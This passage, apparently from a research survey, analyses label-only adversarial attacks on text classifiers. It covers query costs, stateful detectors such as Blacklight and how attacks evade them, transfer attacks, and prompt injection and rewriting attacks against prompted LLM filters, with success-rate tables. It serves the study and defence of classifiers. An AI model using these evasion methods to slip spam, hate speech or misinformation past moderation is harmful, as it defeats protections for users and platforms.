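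Attacks that use few queries can still be expensive. Bethany and colleagues report a cost of $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, enough for 580 to 970 of the short classification queries in the example above. They estimate that stopping after five rounds would keep most of the successes at half the cost. The two attacks by Sultana and colleagues, which run for up to eight rounds, cost an average of $0.015 and $0.070 per text with GPT-4o.

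Rate limits set a minimum time for an attack. If a service accepts r queries a minute, Q queries take at least Q / r minutes. At 60 queries a minute, 2,000 queries take about 33 minutes, which is little trouble for a developer. The attacks on Amazon's service took between 5.7 and 9.3 minutes per review. But if an end user can test a filter only by posting comments, and the site allows 20 comments a day, even 100 queries take five days.

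### Detecting runs of similar texts

Most attacks send the victim many versions of one text, and ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this difference to recognize an attack in progress. The defender stores a compact description h(x) of each recent query and flags a new query x_t if

min d(h(x_t), h(x_i)) < θ,

where d is a distance, θ is a threshold and the minimum runs over the stored queries x_i. The defender can then reject the query or suspend the account.

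A later system, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), turns each image into a small set of hash values, short codes that mostly stay the same when the image changes slightly. It flags an image that shares enough codes with an earlier one. Most of the attacks in its tests needed thousands of queries, and Blacklight detected them within the first two to six. It compares queries from all accounts because an attacker can spread an attack over several. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* found that the attacks that needed the fewest queries could beat a detector with a separate record for each account by using two or three accounts.

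Nearly all of this work concerns images. The first version of *Blacklight* left text to future research, but the conference version (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) added a demonstration on text classification. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* repeated that test on 100 texts with a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%.

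The same paper then tried an attack that adjusts how different its queries are from one another until the detector accepts them. It succeeded on 78% of texts but changed 20% of the words on average, twice the limit that many papers set. The detector made the attack produce worse texts. The paper does not report checking whether the texts kept their meaning.

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. In tests with about a million images, raising Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with a million inputs a day would get 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of such systems and shows how detection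 trades off against false alarms. False alarms may be a bigger problem for text than for photographs, since people often send near-identical text, such as form letters, standard replies and corrected drafts.

Research on language-model traffic in 2026 uses similar ideas against other threats:

- *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) links similar queries in a graph to find people who are trying to extract a developer's hidden instructions.
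- *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent queries with past normal traffic to find attempts to copy a model. An attack of 50 queries might be too small to show up in a large batch.
- *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests two warning signs, which are a series of prompts that differ by only a few characters and usage that repeatedly stops just short of a quota.

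A detector that counts the characters changed between queries would be suited to catching synonym attacks, whose queries share most of their words. It would probably miss the attack by Bethany and colleagues, which rewrites the whole sentence each time. A detector that compares the queries' meanings would have a better chance of catching it.

### When some queries cost more than others

A spammer whose test message gets through has lost nothing, while one whose message the filter catches may lose the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore separate the two kinds of query:

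cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Q_total is the total number of queries, and each has a base cost, c₀. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier labels as bad, and each of these has an additional cost, c_flagged. For example, the attacker's account may be suspended, and having to buy new accounts makes every flagged query expensive.

Debenedetti and colleagues examined label-only attacks on images and found that between 50% and 84% of the attacks' queries would be flagged. They then redesigned some of the attacks to reduce that share. If the boundary between "bad" and "acceptable" lies somewhere along a line of 128 steps, repeated halving finds it in seven queries, about half of them flagged. Moving in single steps from the acceptable side may take over 100 queries, but only the last one is flagged.

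The new attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In the most extreme case, flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. This trade makes sense only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

Two later papers criticize the result. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that unflagged queries are not free. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred remaining flagged queries are still more than enough to alert a defender.

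The papers on the text attacks in the table of budgets report only total queries, but the earlier worked examples show how the number of flagged queries could differ from the total. If "positive" is the label the attacker wants to avoid, the score-based attack was flagged on 11 of its 12 queries, because it started from the original sentence. The attack that started from a misclassified text was flagged on six of ten. If each query counts as 1 and each flagged query adds another 100, the totals are 1,112 for the first attack and 610 for the second.

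Published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of queries that would be flagged for two newer attacks. On MR, 28.84% of the texts that LBA selected during its search received a wrong label, so about 71% would be flagged. PivotAttack accepts a pivot set only if it estimates that at least 85% of the masked copies keep the original label. Every copy that keeps the label would be flagged, so PivotAttack may be among the easiest attacks to notice even though it needs few queries in total.

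### Attacks without queries to the victim

A transfer attack avoids budgets and query detectors by doing its search on a substitute model. Its premise is that the substitute and the victim make some of the same mistakes. If the attacker uses only texts that misled the substitute, then

P(victim misled) = P(substitute misled) × P(victim misled | substitute misled).

The last factor is the transfer rate, the share of successful attacks on the substitute that also mislead the target. It can't be worked out from the overall success rate alone. An overall rate of 3.9% could mean that the attack misled the substitute on 10% of texts and 39% of those attacks transferred, or that it misled the substitute on 90% of texts and only 4.3% transferred.

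Bethany and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on political claims, attacked it with TextFooler and three similar methods, and tested the altered claims on the fact-checkers. The best method succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against three modern systems. Their own attack, which queried the fact-checkers directly, succeeded on between 19.95% and 40.34%.

The comparison is weak evidence about transfer, because the attacks on RoBERTa were also limited to ten queries, while an attacker can query their own substitute as often as they like. Ten queries are not enough for TextFooler even to rank the words in an average claim. The victim models also search for evidence before classifying a claim, which RoBERTa does not, so their mistakes were more likely than usual to differ from RoBERTa's.

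Sultana and colleagues report strong transfer from a prompted language model to ready-made classifiers for spam, fake news, toxic comments and hate speech. They gave these classifiers texts that had misled the language model. On spam, fake news and toxic comments, the classifiers had recognized between 90% and 100% of the unaltered harmful texts. The experiment doesn't show whether a text that misleads one prompted model, such as GPT-4o, would mislead another.

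A fixed set of adversarial texts is a transfer attack on every model tested on it. The best-known example for language models is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues published in 2021. They applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, including the sentiment benchmark SST-2. Around 90% of the resulting texts had changed in meaning or also misled human readers, so the researchers removed these and added the rest to the benchmark.

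Testing models on a fixed set of published adversarial texts takes one query per text and gives every model the same inputs. This approach assumes that texts that misled older models are still a fair sample of what misleads newer ones. A low score reveals real errors, but a new model may score well only because it makes different mistakes, which a search aimed at that model could find, or because its developers trained on the published texts.

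### How much effort real attackers make

In the 2022 position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues draw on three industry case studies to argue that people who evade machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics suited to the particular system. Companies have therefore given little priority to the attacks that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to describe attackers by the costs and benefits of each action. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that most security classifiers are used alongside blocklists, rate limits and human reviewers, which make an attack harder than it looks in a laboratory.

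This argument is strong for text filters because spammers can misspell or rewrite their messages with almost no effort. A query-based attack is worthwhile only when simple changes fail and the particular message matters.

The usual reply is that a test should cover attackers stronger than those seen so far. Carlini and colleagues' point about well-informed attackers supports this, as long as the weaker attackers have the same goals and are allowed the same edits. The record of past attacks is also incomplete, because defenders mainly study the attacks they notice. Attackers who use simple tricks today may do so only because those tricks still work.

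Attacks are also becoming less laborious. Those by Bethany and colleagues and by Sultana and colleagues need no gradients, scores or training, because a general language model rewrites each text for between two and 50 cents. This weakens the claim that such methods take too much work for ordinary attackers, although both papers tested them on research datasets and neither reports anyone using them in practice.

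This reply is limited because a classifier that resists synonym substitution may not resist misspellings, pictures of text or messages split into several parts, which the test did not allow. A spam filter could do well against every attack in the table of budgets and still miss the tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues have in mind.

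## Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models compared

A label-only attack needs little adjustment to run against either kind of classifier, because the attacker sends a text and reads a label in both cases. But the two kinds produce that label in different ways, and only some of the differences help the attacker. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects an attacker who faces a prompted classifier instead of a fine-tuned one.

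| Property | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted classifier | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Always one of the fixed labels | Free text, possibly a refusal or an answer without a label | Helps if the product lets unlabelled texts through, hinders if it blocks them |
| Decision rule | In the weights until the next training | Partly in a hidden prompt that the operator can rewrite | Hinders, mainly when reusing old texts |
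| Identical calls | Normally the same answer | The answer may vary | Hinders the search, helps an attacker who can resubmit |
| Score | One probability for each label | Token probabilities that depend on wording | Hinders, though stated confidence is an extra source |
| Role of the text | Data only | Data, but the model may follow instructions in it | Helps |
| Reasoning before the answer | None | Optional | Probably hinders a little |

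### Refusals and answers without a label

A fine-tuned classifier always picks the label with the highest score, so it gives even nonsense a valid label. The operator of a prompted classifier has to extract a label from the model's written answer, which sometimes doesn't contain one. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) includes an example in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asked whether a text was toxic, replied that it could not generate toxic text.

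Other answers fail because they are in the wrong format. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) omits the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 from its results for prompted classifiers because their outputs were invalid. Larger models can fail this way too. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), two runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro at its maximum temperature of 1.5 scored zero, largely because the model no longer produced valid JSON, the format the program expected.

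How much a refusal helps an attacker depends on what the product does next. If a comment filter publishes everything it cannot label, making the model refuse helps the attacker as much as making it answer "harmless". If the filter holds such comments for a person to review, a refusal gains the attacker nothing and uses up a query. Operators can avoid most formatting failures by restricting the model to a list of allowed answers.

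The success rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 30 texts out of 100 and makes the model refuse another ten. The success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures, and 40% if they count as successes because the product lets those texts through. *PivotAttack* leaves refused texts out, which would give 33% here.

### A rule that the operator can rewrite

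The operator of a prompted classifier can change its decision rule in minutes by editing a sentence in the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even minor changes to a prompt or its settings can substantially change the labels.

Changing the prompt is mainly a problem for an attacker who collects successful texts for later use, since a text that barely misled the model under the old prompt may fail under the new one. A change during a search also makes the earlier answers unreliable. But an attacker who can query the product directly is always testing the current prompt, even without seeing it, and can restart the search. The new prompt may also cause errors that the old one did not.

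Fine-tuned classifiers also change, but more slowly. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) expect social networks to update their misinformation filters often to keep up with current topics.

Training a classifier on labelled examples can teach it where the boundaries between labels lie, which a prompt only describes in words. Chen, Yang and Hayou compared the two approaches on competition problems from seven branches of mathematics. When prompted, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B correctly labelled 58.5% of problems, averaged across the branches. A small classifier trained on the same model's internal features averaged 79.1%. On prealgebra, the figures were 18.7% and 53.0%.

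The boundary between algebra and prealgebra is partly a convention of the dataset, so a model without labelled examples has to infer where it lies. This helps an attacker because the model already mislabels many texts, and more of the ones it labels correctly are probably close to the boundary.

### Answers that vary between identical calls

A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same label each time it receives the same text, whereas a prompted classifier's label can change by chance when the temperature is above zero. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the output should in theory be repeatable at a temperature of zero, because the model should always choose the most likely token.

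Prompted language models often give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of zero. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models sort German survey answers into categories twice, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Agreement between the two runs, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for Mistral NeMo, 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for Llama 3.2. One possible explanation in the paper is that providers replace a temperature of zero with a very small number, since the formula divides by the temperature. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025) also found small differences between repeated calls at a temperature of zero.

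The variation can be much larger. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts on which two runs agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro with reasoning switched on, κ stayed at about 0.77 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0 to 1. With two equally common labels, a κ of 0.80 would mean that the runs disagreed on one text in ten.

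Language models differ widely in how often they change their label when given the same text again. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used seven open models to label 100 texts from each of 14 studies, ten times each at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 (8B) and GPT-OSS-20B changed their labels on the most texts, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much more stable. Labels generally changed more often in the more difficult studies, which suggests that random variation is greatest for the texts an attacker can most easily push across the decision boundary.

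Random variation in the model's labels makes the search harder because the attacker may keep a useless edit or discard a good one. The attacker can reduce such mistakes by sending each text three times and taking the majority label. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of differing from the model's usual label, the majority differs only 0.7% of the time, but a budget of 100 queries then covers only 33 texts.

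An operator can also classify each text several times and take a majority vote, which the methodological guide recommends for smoothing out random changes. Without a vote, an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly needs only one favorable answer. Voting makes a text less likely to get through by chance, but it requires more calls and gives the attacker more reliable answers.

### Scores that depend on wording

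A fine-tuned classifier's final layer has one output for each label, whereas a language model divides its probability among all the ways of writing the answer. Formento and colleagues note that the probability of the next token mainly reflects the model's confidence in the wording rather than the meaning.

Suppose a prompted classifier gives "Negative" a probability of 0.55, "negative" 0.25 and "Positive" 0.20. An edit to the review changes these to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The total probability of a negative answer is still 0.80, but an attacker who looks only at "Negative" sees a fall from 0.55 to 0.40 and keeps a useless edit. Normalizing over the two capitalized labels does not solve the problem, because the value for "Negative" still falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

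The attacker can add up the probabilities of all the spellings of a label if the interface returns them. The prompts in *PivotAttack* ask for a single digit, which avoids most of the difficulty caused by multiple spellings. Without token probabilities, a developer can still ask a prompted model to state its confidence, which is impossible with a conventional fine-tuned classifier.

### Instructions inside the text

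A conventional fine-tuned classifier treats an instruction in the text as more words to classify. A prompted model receives the operator's instructions and the text to be labelled as one sequence of tokens, and it may treat a sentence in the text as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by adding instructions meant to control the answer. The attacker can leave the original message unchanged and does not need to find words that the model misjudges.

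An attacker who inserts an instruction into the message has to know or guess the operator's prompt. The instruction must produce an answer that the operator's program accepts, and the same answer can have opposite effects under different prompts. If one operator asks whether a message is spam and another asks whether it is safe, "yes" blocks the message in the first system and lets it through in the second. Rewording the message does not depend on the answer format in this way.

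The attack's success also depends on whether the developer trained the model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in the user's text. Sultana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to such training and say that Llama 3 does not strictly distinguish the operator's instructions from the user's text.

They assume an attacker who sees only labels and may not know which language model the product uses. All the texts in their tests were harmful or false, and the victim had labelled them correctly before the attack. The table gives success rates for three methods:

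- Inserted instructions come from an earlier prompt-injection attack.
- PromptAttack, another earlier method, has a language model make small changes such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases by following fixed instructions.
- Guided rewriting is the more elaborate of Sultana and colleagues' own two attacks. It uses the victim's answers to decide how to rewrite the text.

| Victim | Dataset | Inserted instructions | PromptAttack | Guided rewriting |
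|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | SMS spam | 38.14% | 0% | 63.54% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Second spam dataset | 67.34% | 0% | 61.28% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Hate speech | 100% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Toxic comments | 44% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Fake news | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | SMS spam | 0% | 1% | 51.51% |
| GPT-4o | Second spam dataset | 0.69% | 0% | 47.36% |
| GPT-4o | Hate speech | 2.15% | 0% | 96.81% |
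| GPT-4o | Toxic comments | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Fake news | 5.81% | 1.15% | 65.48% |

Inserted instructions worked far better against Llama 3 than against GPT-4o, which fits Sultana and colleagues' explanation. But two models are not enough to separate the effect of this training from their other differences. Inserted instructions are also easy to spot. A simple check by a language model caught all the successful insertions and flagged none of the original texts, but missed at least 92% of the rewritten texts.

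Small changes of wording can fool prompted models, even though PromptAttack almost always failed. Formento and colleagues tested word-substitution attacks that use the victim's answers during the search. Against GPT-4o, these attacks succeeded on between 5% and 28% of film-review sentences. The tasks differ, but feedback from the victim probably explains part of the difference in success rates.

The success rates for guided rewriting are probably too high, because some rewritten texts no longer did what the originals did. If a rewritten comment is no longer hateful, for example, the classifier is right to let it through. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewritten texts and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive. Many spam messages had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, although a real spammer could put these back. Some of the fake news had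 become openly fictional, but the model that checked similarity still gave it a high score.

### Reasoning before the answer

A prompted model can write out its reasoning before it gives a label. This might make it harder to mislead, because the model considers the whole text before it answers. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) gives some theoretical support. It proves that the effect of a change in the input shrinks as the number of reasoning steps grows, but that even infinitely many steps would not remove it. An edit to a text near the boundary between two labels could therefore still change its label.

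*PivotAttack* directly compares the standard prompt with a step-by-step reasoning prompt and a persona prompt on SST-2, the film-review sentences. The victim is Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning. The averages below cover all eight attacks in the paper.

| Prompt | Not fine-tuned: PivotAttack | Not fine-tuned: average | Fine-tuned: PivotAttack | Fine-tuned: average |
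|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2% | 45.5% | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| Reasoning | 46.8% | 36.9% | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| Persona | 45.1% | 36.9% | 24.2% | 18.0% |

Prompting the model to reason made the attacks less successful, but the persona prompt reduced their success at least as much without asking for any reasoning. The benefit may therefore come from a longer or more specific prompt. The paper does not give the model's clean accuracy with either prompt, so both may also have improved its labels in general.

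*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested newer models, using Gemini, Claude and GPT to detect messages that try to manipulate a chatbot. Without reasoning, every model had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Nobody had adapted the attacks to these classifiers through repeated queries. Reasoning was also limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and to a "low" effort setting for GPT, so more reasoning might give a different result.

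Reasoning could also make the attacker's task more difficult by adding random variation to the labels.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

*PivotAttack* also comes closest to a controlled comparison. It attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 queries per text, both as a fine-tuned classifier and as a prompted model. The table gives results for the paper's main attack, which looks for a group of words that keeps the label from changing and then replaces those words. Yahoo stands for Yahoo! Answers, and Amazon for product reviews labelled positive or negative.

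| Dataset | Clean accuracy, prompted | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | Attack success, prompted | Attack success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.0% | 98.3% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Yahoo | 23.7% | 64.0% | 93.5% | 46.2% |
| MR | 79.7% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Amazon | 88.5% | 97.1% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 85.3% | 95.8% | 52.6% | 29.6% |

Attacks succeed more often against the prompted version on every dataset, but there are several reasons to doubt that prompting makes a classifier more vulnerable.

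*PivotAttack* defines the attack success rate as "the proportion of successfully misclassified examples" and says that it follows earlier work such as LimeAttack. In LimeAttack, Zhu and colleagues count texts that the victim had already misclassified as successes. If *PivotAttack* does the same, part of each success rate is the victim's clean error rate. Its main results are consistent with this, since every attack's success rate is higher than the victim's clean error rate on the same dataset. Gemma 3 misclassified 80.4% of the Yahoo questions before any attack, and the eight attacks on it had success rates between 82.8% and 88.7%.

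If s is the reported success rate and e is the clean error rate, removing the original errors gives

adjusted success rate = (s − e) / (1 − e).

| Dataset | Adjusted success, prompted | Adjusted success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Yahoo | 72.6% | 15.9% |
| MR | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| Amazon | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| SST-2 | 44.4% | 26.5% |

On this reading, the difference on MR disappears, but the prompted version is still easier to mislead on the other four datasets. It is unclear from the paper's wording which reading is right.

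The difference in clean accuracy matters even if the reported rates leave out the original errors. A model that is less accurate probably has more texts near its decision boundary, where a single synonym can change the label. The Yahoo result is the clearest case, since random guessing among ten topics would already be right 10% of the time. Suppose the prompted model knew the topic of some questions and guessed the rest at random. To reach an accuracy of 23.7%, it would have to know about 15% of the answers, and more than a third of its correct labels would be lucky guesses. Almost any edit might change those. (The prompt for this dataset also contained examples, although the paper calls the setting zero-shot, a term for prompts without examples.)

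Low clean accuracy seems to explain much of the prompted model's weakness to attack, but perhaps not all of it. On MR, where the prompted model had a clean accuracy of 79.7%, PivotAttack succeeded against it on 44.1% of the reviews. The attack succeeded more often against a convolutional network trained on the task (51.5%, with a clean accuracy of 76.5%) and against BERT (47.5%, with a clean accuracy of 85.0%). On SST-2, however, it succeeded more often against the prompted model (52.6%) than against a convolutional network of about the same accuracy (46.4%).

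The experiment also leaves out most of the differences in the table at the start of this section. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 has no separate classification layer and, much like the prompted version, receives an instruction and writes a single digit. The comparison therefore measures the effect of training on labelled examples, not of free text, a hidden prompt or a different kind of score.

Finally, the model is very small. Llama 3 (70B), which Sultana and colleagues attacked, has almost 50 times as many parameters. Larger models usually rely less on labelled examples, so fine-tuning might make less difference for them.

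### Results in the other direction

In some experiments, prompted models were harder to mislead than fine-tuned ones. In tests by Guo and colleagues, label-only attacks misled fine-tuned BERT on 97.13% of Yelp reviews and prompted Llama 2 on 63.11%, although the rates on MR were nearly equal. BERT and Llama 2 are different models, so this comparison, like the one in *PivotAttack*, does not isolate the effect of prompting.

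Chen, Yang and Hayou found a larger difference using disguised mathematics problems. Their classifiers labeled each text as mainly mathematics, code or general prose. GPT-4o rewrote 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy level changed the vocabulary, the medium level also changed the structure, and the hard level turned each problem into something like a bug report. The table shows the share of problems that each classifier still labeled as mathematics.

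| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Nano, prompted | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the average of all tokens | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the last token | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Before the rewriting, the two trained classifiers recognized 86.9% and 96.8% of the same problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned to rely on vocabulary, so programming words caused them to misclassify the problems. The classifiers' only mathematical training examples were primary-school word problems, which may have made this error more likely.

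The researchers trained only a small network on top of Qwen3's unchanged weights, so these classifiers are not fully fine-tuned. The base models also differ, and GPT-5 may be more capable than Qwen3-32B. The paper gives no results for a prompted Qwen3 on the disguised problems, which would have separated the effect of prompting from the effect of the base model. The rewriting was also the same for every classifier and used no feedback, so an attacker who adapted the texts to GPT-5 might have done better.

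The results are still compatible with those in *PivotAttack*, because training on labelled examples may make a model more secure on texts that resemble the examples and less secure on texts that don't. Synonym substitution leaves most of a review unchanged, whereas the disguised problems do not resemble anything in the training data.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

A larger fine-tuned model is not always safer than a smaller one. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA to test this on four kinds of misinformation task. They fine-tuned BERT and two Google Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and ran eight attacks with no limit on queries. The attacks had access to the classifier's scores, although one did not use them.

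Each attack receives the average over all texts of

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the attack changed the classifier's decision and 0 otherwise. The two similarities measure, from 0 to 1, how close the changed text is to the original. An attack therefore scores well only if it often succeeds and keeps the text close to the original. BERT-Attack, for example, changed 83% of the decisions in the fact-checking task, with average similarities of 0.72 in meaning and 0.95 in characters, for a score of about 0.57.

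The table shows the highest score any attack reached, so a lower score means a more robust classifier. The first three columns of figures cover only misinformation the classifier had recognized, which is what a real attacker would want to disguise. The last three cover all texts, including those the classifier had already mislabelled.

| Task | BERT, misinformation | Gemma 2B, misinformation | Gemma 7B, misinformation | BERT, all | Gemma 2B, all | Gemma 7B, all |
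|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news articles | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Rumors | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are no less vulnerable, and that smaller ones may be better suited to tasks with hostile users. They base this on the misinformation results, where BERT is the most robust of the three models on every task except news articles. The largest difference is in fact checking, where the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT.

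The other columns support only the weaker conclusion that size did not reliably make these classifiers more or less robust. Over all texts, Gemma 7B was the most robust on two of the four tasks and BERT on the other two. Gemma 7B has a slightly lower average than BERT in both settings (0.45 against 0.47, and 0.42 against 0.46) because it did so well on news articles. On that task, in the misinformation setting, the best attack on Gemma 7B needed 2,313 queries per text, compared with 754 for BERT.

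The researchers also trained BERT and Gemma differently. They adjusted BERT's own weights, but for Gemma they trained a small set of added weights on a compressed copy of the model, which takes fewer computing resources. This may explain some of the difference between the two models.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used an attack that needs the model's gradients and also found mixed results for fine-tuned classifiers. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. However, larger models usually took more computation to attack, even relative to their pretraining computation. Neither study tested whether size makes a prompted classifier more robust.

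### Models of 2026

No published experiment appears to have run a query-based word-substitution attack on a general language model from 2026 prompted to classify text. New papers still test their attacks on much older models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests its attack on BERT and a convolutional network. The prompted models attacked in *PivotAttack* are the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

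The closest evidence from 2026 is *JevAdvBench*, which reports a 46.3% attack success rate against Jev. Jev is a decision model, so the result may not carry over to a general model that writes its label as text. No published study compares prompted and fine-tuned versions of a 2026 model under the same attack.
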